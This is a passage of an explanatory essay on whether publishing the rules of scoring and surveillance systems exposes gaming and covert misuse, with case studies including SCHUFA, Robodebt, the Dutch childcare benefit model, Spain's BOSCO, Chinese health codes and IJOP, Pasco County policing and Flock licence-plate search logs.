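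None of this has revealed covert discrimination by SCHUFA. It is also unclear how much of the new openness is due to the courts, since SCHUFA says it began its transparency drive in 2022, before the first major EU ruling against its practices in December 2023.

### Better scores without better borrowers

Talbert claims in The Regulatory Review that a whole industry raises people's credit scores without making them more creditworthy, but gives no data. The industry does exist. In 2024 the CFPB announced that it would return $1.8 billion to 4.3 million customers of credit-repair companies that had charged illegal advance fees. But the number of people who paid for help doesn't show whether their scores rose or whether they became better borrowers.

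The clearest example of gaming is "piggybacking", in which someone pays to be added to the credit card account of a stranger with a long, clean record. The account's history then appears on the buyer's report, though the buyer's own habits haven't changed. Brevoort, Avery and Canner, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Credit Where None Is Due?* that this could raise scores substantially, especially for people with short histories. In 2007 FICO, the main US scoring company, said it would stop counting such accounts, but it reversed the decision the next year. Ignoring them would also have hurt people who shared an account with a spouse, and Regulation B requires lenders to consider the history of those shared accounts.

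US credit agencies must delete a bankruptcy from a person's report after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), David Musto found that scores and credit limits then rose sharply, but that these borrowers later fell behind more often than their full records would have predicted. Their scores rose because of the law rather than gaming, but successful gaming would presumably mislead lenders in the same way.

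Information about scores can also make people better borrowers. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with more than 400,000 people repaying student loans. Those who were sent messages saying they could view their score made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. They saw their score but not the formula behind it, so the experiment doesn't rule out more gaming once the formula is public.

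Goldman Sachs went further by giving some rejected Apple Card applicants personal instructions, such as paying on time and reducing their debts. More than 70,000 people had enrolled in the program by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The instructions mostly describe what a careful borrower would do anyway. The regulator did not report how well the approved customers later repaid.

SCHUFA's points table will provide a better test because it shows exactly which actions raise a score. People can't quickly acquire a 15-year-old credit card, but they can avoid enquiries about new accounts and cards. Having none in a year earns 117 points, and having three or more earns nothing. Some people who complained to German consumer organisations said they felt pressure not to switch to cheaper providers in case it lowered their score. Staying would keep their points but mean paying higher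 bills, which would do little to make them safer borrowers.

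## Simple rules in benefits, grading and fraud detection

Governments also decide many cases by simple arithmetic. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia used such a rule, later known as Robodebt, to claim that about 433,000 people owed at least A$1.763 billion in overpaid benefits. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

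Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the totals their employers had given the tax office. When an employer reported a single figure for the whole financial year, the program spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose Ruth earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and draws benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

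| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings she reported per fortnight | None needed, as she claimed no benefits | A$0 |
| Earnings that averaging assumed per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings she seems to have hidden | A$0 | A$13,000 in total |

Averaging understates Ruth's earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't help her because she claimed nothing then. The department that ran the scheme asked people to explain such gaps online. If Ruth didn't reply, or confirmed the annual total because it was correct, the department could bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

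### What Australian officials concealed

People soon worked out what was wrong with the calculation, although the debt notices didn't explain it. The online system went into full operation in September 2016, and by December the press was running many stories about false debts. That month the national body for welfare charities told the minister in a letter that averaging was producing inaccurate results.

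In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, found that officials had mainly concealed legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. The table is based on the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said that no new law was needed |
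| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was lawful | Officials withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false explanation |
| By mid-2018 | Members of a tribunal cancelled debts because averaging did not prove them | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that the law did not permit averaging | Officials never had the draft completed and did not act on it |
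| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculated that person's debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government settled a second court case and stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

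The scheme therefore survived for almost three years after newspapers exposed its central fault. Inspection even helped to prolong it, because the Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited that report against their critics. The tribunal's decisions had little wider effect, partly because nobody published them. Two benefit recipients' court cases ended Robodebt by forcing the government to get a legal opinion it could not ignore.

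Robodebt was unlawful by design, and it became covert misuse when officials hid what they knew about the law. Proving this concealment took much longer than finding the error in the calculation. When the Federal Court approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 government documents, which allowed the victims' lawyers to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The claim never went to trial, but the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

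The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people, including a former minister. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. The Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. The compensation comes from public funds, so those responsible have personally lost little compared with the harm.

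The government changed how it prepares such schemes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Cabinet ministers receive, with each proposal, any legal advice on whether it needs a new law. According to the anti-corruption body, the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies answer the Ombudsman. These reforms improve disclosure inside government, where the concealment began.

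### England's exam grades in 2020

In England, a rule for awarding exam grades lasted only four days after its first results came out. The government had cancelled the summer exams in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to submit a grade for each student and rank the students within each grade in its guidance *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020). Ofqual also told students in the guidance that exam boards would standardise the grades, because teachers in some schools might be more generous than those in others.

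Ofqual published the method with the first results, on 13 August, in a 319-page report called *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. For most classes, it worked roughly like this:

1. Take the spread of grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. Move the spread up or down if this year's class had better or worse results in earlier exams than those students.
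3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students had recently got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. If this year's class of 20 had earlier results similar to theirs, it would get two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. If the teacher had given five students an A, the third, fourth and fifth in the ranking would drop to a B. The best student could not get the top grade, A*, however good they were, because nobody at the school had recently got one. For very small classes, the exam boards relied on the teachers' grades instead, which tended to help private schools.

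On 17 August the government decided to award the teachers' grades, according to *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that in the end students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

People could find the problem without reading 319 pages because they could compare every student's result with a teacher's grade. The results also came out on the same day across the country, and many students needed them to take up a university place. Ruth would have found it much harder to challenge a Robodebt claim. She might have needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months.

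Publishing the method still let students see that their school's past results had lowered their grades, so they could object to the rule instead of appealing one by one. A student who saw only the lower grade might have blamed a clerical mistake.

The fault was in the model's design. There was no covert misuse, because Ofqual had announced that it would adjust the grades and the model worked as intended. The case shows how quickly people can expose an unfair rule when each of them can check the result, but not whether they would catch an operator that was hiding something. The prospect of scrutiny also did not stop Ofqual from using the rule, presumably because it thought standardising grades was fairer than leaving them alone.

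### Nationality in a Dutch risk score

The benefits arm of the Dutch tax office used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which claims for rent and childcare benefits its staff should check by hand. Parliament heard of the model in 2013 but did not see its contents. Training on past claims that had turned out to be correct or incorrect produced a readable scorecard that listed the points for each indicator. Hardly anyone was allowed to see the scorecard, and even the caseworkers didn't know why the model had selected the claims they checked.

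One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The May 2018 scorecard added eight points for one answer and subtracted one for the other. The agency's director confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk score, although it could not trigger a check by itself. These details come from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

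The investigation began with people who had never seen the scorecard. According to Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax office was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained that half of its parents had lost their childcare benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw also investigated.

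After tip-offs in April and July 2017, the data protection authority questioned the tax office, which replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Like New York's inspectors under Local Law 144, the authority at first depended on what the operator chose to tell it. In April 2019 the director admitted that the reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. That month the authority visited the agency, questioned staff, inspected the computer systems and demanded documents, including the scorecards.

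The tip-offs were partly wrong about the model, which treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport like any other Dutch citizen. But they led investigators to a different use of nationality, which the authority judged unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020, about seven years after the model came into use. By then the agency had already removed the indicator, first from the childcare model in October 2018, because it no longer improved the predictions, and later from the rent model, according to a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

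The letter also says that the deputy ombudsman questioned the use of the indicator in 2013. After hearing the agency's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. An outsider had therefore spotted the problem in the model's first year, but the agency kept the indicator for another five years.

In July 2013 an official asked for monthly lists of all applicants' nationalities, to look for organised fraud. An employee later deleted the queries, and the tax office said it could no longer find the results. The authority therefore could not tell how often anyone had run the queries or what staff had done with the results. A usage log could have shown at least how often they were run.

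The childcare benefits scandal was much larger than the model. The tax office wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and strict rules let it stop and reclaim a family's benefit because a small part of the parents' own contribution was missing. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, according to Clifford Chance's *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022). The data protection authority (AP) fined the tax office €2.75 million that year for discriminatory practices, and a further €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

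The model's contribution to the harm is less clear. It selected nearly 93,000 claims, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling na* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, compared how staff handled these claims with how they handled claims selected in other ways. It found no sign that staff had treated people selected by the model more harshly. Two professors oversaw the study, but agency staff reviewed the files, one of the two comparison groups was unsuitable, and the study did not assess whether the model had selected the right people. So the model made foreign applicants more likely to face a check, while much of the damage came from the strict rules that staff applied to everyone they checked.

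Publishing the scorecard would probably have exposed the nationality indicator sooner, because people tend to notice a bias that is written openly into a model. A second indicator's link with nationality was harder to recognise. When parliament demanded the model in 2021, the minister said that the software could not be handed over but released more than 70 documents about it. One of them listed an indicator based on the age of a person's citizen service number and gave its purpose as determining how long someone had been in the country. The government did not point out the link with nationality until five months later, in a letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022). Neither the scorecard nor the list of indicators could have revealed that officials had also used the risk scores in other investigations. The government admitted this in the same letter, contrary to what parliament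 had been told in December.

It is less certain that publication would have prevented the discrimination, as the OpenGlobalRights essay suggests it would. Officials had included nationality partly because a criminal group had fraudulently claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because they believed foreign applicants made more mistakes. They might have defended the indicator in public, as the US housing agency did with its racial rules.

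This case is closer than the English one to covert misuse, because the agency used an unlawful rule and gave its regulator a false answer about it. But the authority's findings do not establish that officials knew the rule was unlawful or that they lied.

### BOSCO and the request for its source code

Spain's BOSCO program decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The law sets the conditions, so anyone can read the rules BOSCO is supposed to apply, but the government has fought to keep the program's code secret.

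Civio, a Spanish group that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specifications, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply. Spain's Council of Transparency and Good Governance upheld Civio's complaint only in part and refused access to the code on intellectual property grounds, according to its *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*.

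Civio could still check BOSCO's results against the law. In 2019 it revealed errors that kept eligible people from receiving the discount, as Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts. Suppose, for example, that a law gives a discount to households with low incomes and to all large families, whatever they earn. If a program checks income first and rejects everyone whose income it can't confirm, it will turn away large families who qualify. A tester can discover this without seeing any code, by submitting a large family's details and comparing the result with the answer the law requires.

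Civio wanted the source code because testing finds only the errors that someone thinks to test for. The courts initially refused. In 2024 the National Court accepted a government report warning that people with the code could attack the system, mine cryptocurrency on it or reach the tax agency's data, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code validating electricity* (2024). Civio argued in its next appeal that the government should at least have considered releasing the code without the sensitive parts, according to its *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025). Unlike a bank or a fraud office, the ministry could hardly claim that disclosure would help people game the criteria, because they were already public in the law.

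The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code on 11 September 2025, about seven years after the dispute began. It ruled that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically justifies secrecy, according to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard for algorithmic* (2025). FSFE (2026), which promotes free software, regards the judgment as a precedent for a constitutional right to study public code.

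The faults that Civio found in BOSCO appear to be errors. They harmed people who were entitled to help, but there is no evidence that anyone introduced them on purpose. The ministry's long resistance, like ICE's over its detention score, doesn't prove that it was hiding misuse, but the resistance did delay the search for further mistakes. Even with the code, Civio would have to confirm that it was the version in use.

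Civio won the case but still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. The ruling may have more effect on other systems. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reported in August that Civio was preparing to use the ruling to request access to algorithms in Spain's social security and public employment services.

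## Surveillance systems

In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a COVID-19 app to keep defrauded bank customers from protesting. The misuse became public within days because the victims knew the rule the officials had broken.

China's health code app gave each person a code, which they had to scan to enter shops, offices and stations. A green code let them in. A red code meant they had COVID-19 or had been close to someone who did, and it normally led to two weeks of quarantine. According to Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes*, local governments ran separate systems, and an official with someone's ID or phone number might be able to change the colour of that person's code.

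Four rural banks in Henan province stopped paying out deposits in April. Customers from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and in June many found that their health codes had turned red. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* puts the official count at 1,317 customers. Of these, 446 had scanned a code after arriving in Henan, and 871 were not in the province.

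The customers could not inspect the app's full formula, which local governments could alter, according to Thornton's *Grid Meets Web*. But the customers knew what a red code was supposed to mean and where they had been. Some could also compare their codes with other people's. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov't Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022) describes two customers who had travelled with their families. In each family, only the customer's code turned red. A district health office claimed that red codes had gone only to people who failed to report their arrival three days ahead. Two other customers replied that they had reported on time.

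The story made national headlines on 13 June. On 22 June, at most about three weeks after the first red codes, the city's disciplinary authorities announced penalties for five people. They found that Feng Xianbin, a department head in the city's epidemic control centre, and his deputy had ordered the red codes without authority. Feng lost his posts, his deputy was demoted, and the three people who carried out the order received demerits.

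National regulations had prohibited this kind of misuse since January 2021, according to *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* (Zhang, 2022). A legal expert quoted in Caixin's *Did Henan Authorities Abuse Virus Controls to Stymie Swindled Bank Depositors?* (2022) thought the officials might also have broken criminal law, but the announced penalties were only administrative and party penalties. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* notes that the announcement did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer details.

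Chinese state media sided with the victims and condemned the red codes, arguing that such misuse would weaken public support for pandemic controls. The national government also had reason to want the local officials stopped, because it needed people to trust the app. Pekingnology expressed hope that the backlash would be enough to deter future misuse.

About two weeks after the punishments, customers reported red codes again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) interviewed nine who had not left their home cities. One said that about 400 customers had planned to gather in Zhengzhou that day. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reports that some saw a message that Henan had rated them high-risk. Several codes turned green soon after their owners called the city's hotline. The city blamed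 a technical fault during an upgrade. The small number of known cases is consistent with either a fault or a second, more limited attempt at intimidation.

Officials could also use force against protesters. Thornton writes that when several thousand customers gathered outside a branch of the central bank that summer, police and men in white shirts beat many of them. Even if exposure discouraged officials from misusing health codes, it did not protect the right to protest.

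### A policing app in Xinjiang

Zhengzhou's officials broke a national rule, but in Xinjiang, in western China, the rules themselves were abusive. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that combines data about residents and picks out people for officials to investigate. Officials have sent some of those people to "political education" camps, which by credible estimates held up to a million people from the Uyghur and other Muslim minorities in 2019.

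Human Rights Watch (2018), a campaign group, first described IJOP in February 2018. The group had also obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to receive IJOP's instructions and send back reports. Anyone could download the app at the time, but its rules were hidden in the code. Over about a year, the group and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app and recreated many of its screens.

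The rules they found were simple. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) concludes that much of the system seemed to work through plain conditional statements. If someone was driving a car registered to another person, for example, an official had to investigate. The app listed 36 types of people who deserved special attention, including:

- people who had stopped using a smartphone
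- people who seldom used their front door
- households that used an abnormal amount of electricity
- people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm"

The app also listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Chinese authorities claimed to be targeting terrorists with precision, but the researchers found the word "terrorism" on what appeared to be only one page of the app.

Residents had to guess what would get them into trouble. One man told Human Rights Watch (2019) that people didn't know whether the apps and web pages on their phones counted as unlawful. If the state had published the list, residents would have known what to avoid, but the state would still have been punishing people for ordinary behaviour.

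The app did not reveal how the central system chose its targets, because the researchers had no password and could not connect to its servers. A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees later supplied some of this information. It recorded why officials had detained each person (Human Rights Watch, 2020). IJOP had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after she received four calls from her sister's foreign number. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but did not accuse any of those people of committing or plotting violence. These outcome data matched the app's rules well enough to suggest that the system was working as its designers intended.

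Some decisions did not follow the rules, and reading the code could not have revealed this. An official told the group that arrest quotas had led police to detain people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy. Later, tired officials filled in the app's forms without really investigating anyone.

Exposure brought consequences abroad. In July 2020 the US government sanctioned Xinjiang's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, as Human Rights Watch had urged. But the group also found a procurement document, dated eight months after its report on the app, for an IJOP system in another region with a large Muslim population. Outsiders had read and understood many of the rules, but no court or newspaper inside China was free to act on the findings, so the fourth of the five conditions was not met.

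### A score for future offenders in Florida

The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, announced in 2011 that his office would use data to prevent crime. The office wrote down a scoring rule, but residents did not learn how the programme really worked until reporters investigated, according to the Online Journalism Awards. The *Tampa Bay Times* published their findings in September 2020, nine years after the programme began.

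The rule appears in the Pasco Sheriff’s Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018). To enter the ranking, a person needed at least two arrests for certain offences, such as burglary, car theft or robbery. Analysts then added up points for the past three years. Suppose Kyle, who is 16, has this record:

| Entry in Kyle's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrest for breaking into a car | 3 |
| Arrest for stealing a car | 3 |
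| Suspected of burgling a house, but never arrested for it | 1.5 |
| Arrest for trespassing | 1 |
| **Subtotal** | **8.5** |
| Extra 10% because the police list him as an active gang member | 0.85 |
| **Total** | **9.35** |

Kyle could gain more points by missing a court date, breaking the terms of his probation, or appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a victim or witness. The manual doesn't specify how many points these add, so he couldn't calculate his score. He also couldn't tell whether his score put him on the list, because analysts reviewed the ranking by hand and chose the 100 highest scorers who were not in custody.

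Deputies had to visit each person on the list at least once every three months and arrest them for any crime, however minor. The manual describes the visits as a chance for people to change. Deputies would hand out a card listing local services and warn that the alternative was "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". A separate list identified schoolchildren who might become offenders, based on their grades, absences and history of abuse at home.

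A reader of the manual could object to all of this, especially the points for unproven suspicions. But the manual doesn't describe how deputies behaved on people's doorsteps. *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020) reported that the programme had singled out almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. A former deputy described the instruction as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

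Some of the families sued with help from the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. The lawsuit produced internal emails and hundreds of hours of body-camera footage. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the firm's account, quotes a deputy who wrote that the goal was "to get them to move away or go to prison". Deputies also fined families for long grass and missing house numbers. In one video, deputies knocked on a man's window late at night and told him to come out for a citation.

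The sheriff's office defended the programme by citing a fall in property crime, but the *Times* had found that the fall matched the trend across the Tampa Bay area. The office replied, in the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, that neighbouring forces used similar methods, so the regional trend supported its case.

 

A federal judge ruled that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but could not settle the families' claims by reading the policies alone and left the deputies' treatment of them for trial. The case ended with the Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), which gave the families $105,000. The agreement states that deputies' visits went beyond what the law allows an ordinary caller at the door, and that the sheriff has ended the programme and will not restart anything similar. Wilson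 calls this an admission that the programme violated the Constitution, although the sheriff denies liability in the agreement.

The office had already stopped keeping the list about three years after the newspaper's investigation, according to the Fund for Investigative Journalism's *Tampa area sheriff drops controversial intelligence program*.

### What licence-plate search logs revealed

For some surveillance tools, the rule is so simple that publishing it would reveal almost nothing. Automated licence-plate readers are the best example. Flock Safety, a US company, runs a network of them that police use in more than 5,000 communities. A typical search works like this:

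1. Roadside cameras photograph passing cars, and software stores each plate with the time and place.
2. An officer enters a plate number and a reason for the search.
3. The software lists where cameras have seen that plate, including cameras that other police forces have chosen to share.
4. The system adds the search to a log, which the forces that shared their cameras can also see.

License plate reader software only checks whether two plates match, and it does this the same way whether an officer is looking for a kidnapper or a former girlfriend. Evidence of misuse therefore has to come from the log of officers' searches.

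Because police departments share their cameras, one small department's log can contain searches from across the country. In 2025 activists used a public records request to get such a log from an Illinois police department, according to The Barbed Wire (2025). That May, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local officers had been running immigration searches, some for ICE, which had no contract with Flock. The reporters counted more than 4,000 searches over roughly a year that were for federal agencies or had a possible immigration purpose.

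Whether these searches were misuse depends on where they took place. Reason noted that Illinois prohibits police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. Some other states allow or encourage local police to help ICE. Flock Safety responded that sharing was a local decision. But communities had generally bought the cameras to find stolen cars and missing people, and many residents did not know about the immigration searches until the logs became public.

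Reader Supported News' *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown* reports that logs from Texas school districts included immigration searches of school camera data, and that several police leaders confirmed running them to help federal officials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches. Techdirt reports that officers ran hundreds of these searches between June 2024 and October 2025, many without mentioning any suspected crime.

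Officers had typed these reasons themselves, knowing the system would keep them. Perhaps they saw nothing wrong with the searches, or did not expect anyone outside the police to read the log. In the Indonesian and Brazilian field studies, audits deterred officials who expected an inspection, so a log that nobody is likely to inspect gives officers much less reason to be careful.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

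Logs can also expose officers who use license-plate readers for private reasons. By August 2026, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) had catalogued more than 100 incidents of abuse, some of them wrongful stops rather than stalking. The database covers only known incidents, so it can't show how common the abuse is.

The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used plate readers to search for his former girlfriend and her new partner 228 times over about four months in 2023. He entered false reasons for the searches, including a missing child and drug investigations. He resigned and lost his police certification, but prosecutors did not charge him. In November 2025, investigators in Georgia arrested the police chief of Braselton on charges including stalking and misusing plate readers.

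A public log can let people discover misuse that affects them without understanding any software or waiting for an auditor. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an officer with misconduct in 2026 after a person he had allegedly tracked looked up their own license plate on a volunteer website that publishes released logs. Like the bank customers in Zhengzhou, this person had knowledge that a stranger reading the records would lack, in this case that an officer they knew had a personal reason to search for them.

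### Weaknesses of the logs

Few police forces could read all the searches that other agencies run on their cameras. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* estimates that a department sharing its cameras nationally would have to review about 150,000 searches a week. At one minute each, that would take 2,500 hours, the weekly work of more than 60 full-time staff. Software could pick out repeated searches for the same plate, but the reasons for searches would be hard to assess automatically because hundreds of thousands of entries contain only "inv", "sus" or "test".

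The log may also be misleading about who ran a search. HaveIBeenFlocked reports that several Flock employees had accounts with the police department in Dunwoody, Georgia. Other departments' logs listed the employees' searches as Dunwoody's, so a reader would have assumed the police had run them.

Cameras can compare every passing license plate with lists of wanted vehicles and alert police to a match without an officer running a search. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one widely used list targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. No officer has to enter a reason before such an alert, so it would probably not appear in a log of manual searches. To find this use, an outsider would need to know which lists each department had switched on.

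Agencies can also share data directly. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, 2025) used public records to show that at least eight police agencies in Washington state opened their networks to the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025.

The most serious weakness is that the company and the police control what the log contains. In December 2025, after many departments had released unredacted logs, Flock told police customers that their logs of other agencies' searches would no longer include officers' names or the plates searched. The company said the change would protect officers and active investigations, which is a reasonable concern because a published plate could warn a suspect or identify a victim. But without plates and names, a stalking victim could not find their own car in the log, and a department could not easily see that one officer from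 another force had searched for the same person 50 times.

Some police forces removed even more. In February 2026, police in El Cajon, California, released more than 16 million rows of network records with every plate and reason blacked out, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026). An independent auditor with the full log could still look for misuse without endangering investigations, but the public would have to rely on that auditor alone.

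### Cancelled contracts and new controls

Publicity changed some contracts and settings. In 2025, Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract lapse, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its own. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) links such decisions to concern about President Trump's immigration crackdown. Ban Flock Cameras' campaign page *Illinois audit finds Flock let federal Customs and Border Protection search state* reports that a state audit found Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois's cameras in violation of state law. Flock promised changes.

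Florida's wildlife police still ran 38 immigration searches in January 2026, after Flock had introduced safeguards, according to Ban the Cams' *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026). The safeguards did not necessarily fail, because Florida authorises state officers to help enforce immigration law. But the searches covered thousands of camera networks around the country, possibly including some in places that object to this use.

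In August 2026, Flock's chief executive said that cities could now block outside searches connected with immigration (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). If the block relies on the reason an officer enters, it will stop only officers who enter the real reason, and others can evade it by typing "stolen car". A city could detect false reasons only by comparing a sample of searches with the case files of the police forces that ran them.

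### City laws on surveillance technology

More than 20 US cities and counties have laws that require public oversight of surveillance technology. Most require police to publish a policy for each tool and get the elected council's approval before using it, and many also require annual reports. The main evaluations examine how well agencies describe their technology, so they don't show whether the laws reduce misuse.

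*Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) found that Seattle city staff sometimes failed to recognise that a tool covered by the city's surveillance ordinance relied on an algorithm. New York City's law requires the police to disclose their surveillance tools but doesn't give the council a veto. In 2022 the city's Department of Investigation found that the police had often grouped several technologies under one policy and described them in general terms. Residents could therefore read the policies without learning what a particular tool did.

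Police can also get around a local law by asking another force for help. San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition in 2019. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the city's officers had since asked outside agencies to run at least five face recognition searches. The department acknowledged that these requests had broken the law. An inventory of San Francisco's technology would not have revealed the searches, because the software belonged to the outside agencies.

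## Published code and open language models

Spain's government warned that anyone with BOSCO's source code could attack the system. Security specialists have argued against this reasoning since at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key has to stay secret, and its owners can replace it if it leaks.

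Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from computer security. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it can give the owners false confidence and keep away outsiders who would have found the flaws. Security researchers have gradually settled on a compromise in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the finding.

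Kerckhoffs's argument applies fairly well to gaming. If a score works only while applicants don't know what is in it, a single leak can ruin it, and the operator has no key to change. The argument applies less well to covert misuse, because Kerckhoffs assumed an honest owner and an outside enemy. Unlike the owner of a cipher, an operator that misuses its own system does not want to hear about its flaws, and a private warning would give it time to alter the records.

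Hall and colleagues think the lessons apply to more than outside attacks, since security engineers aim to keep systems "dependable in the face of malice, error, or mischance". That would include an operator's malice. But an operator that profits from a flaw has no reason to fix it, and Hall and colleagues repeat Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

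### Fraud in public Ethereum contracts

Ethereum is a shared ledger kept by a network of computers whose operators do not trust one another. It also runs programs called smart contracts, which hold and pay out its currency, ether. Every computer that checks a transaction runs the same stored code, and nobody can edit a contract once its creator has installed it. Creators can publish the readable source on Etherscan, a website that confirms it matches the stored code. Readers then know that the published program is the one that runs. Operators of other systems can prove this only with elaborate cryptography.

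Torres, Steichen and State (2019), in *The Art of The Scam*, used software to search contracts created between August 2015 and October 2018 for one kind of fraud. The fraudulent contracts seem to let anyone who pays in take out more than they paid, but trap the payment for the contract's creator.

| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Contracts searched | 2,019,434 |
| Different programs among them | 151,935 |
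| Contracts flagged as fraudulent | 690 |
| Different programs among those flagged | 460 |
| Flagged programs with source code on Etherscan | 323 |
| Programs confirmed as fraudulent by hand | 282 |
| Accounts that lost money to the confirmed programs | 240 |
| Creators' total profit from them | $90,118 |

The profit averaged about $375 per victim. The sums are small, but the study covered only eight known versions of one fraud and counted money only for contracts the researchers had confirmed.

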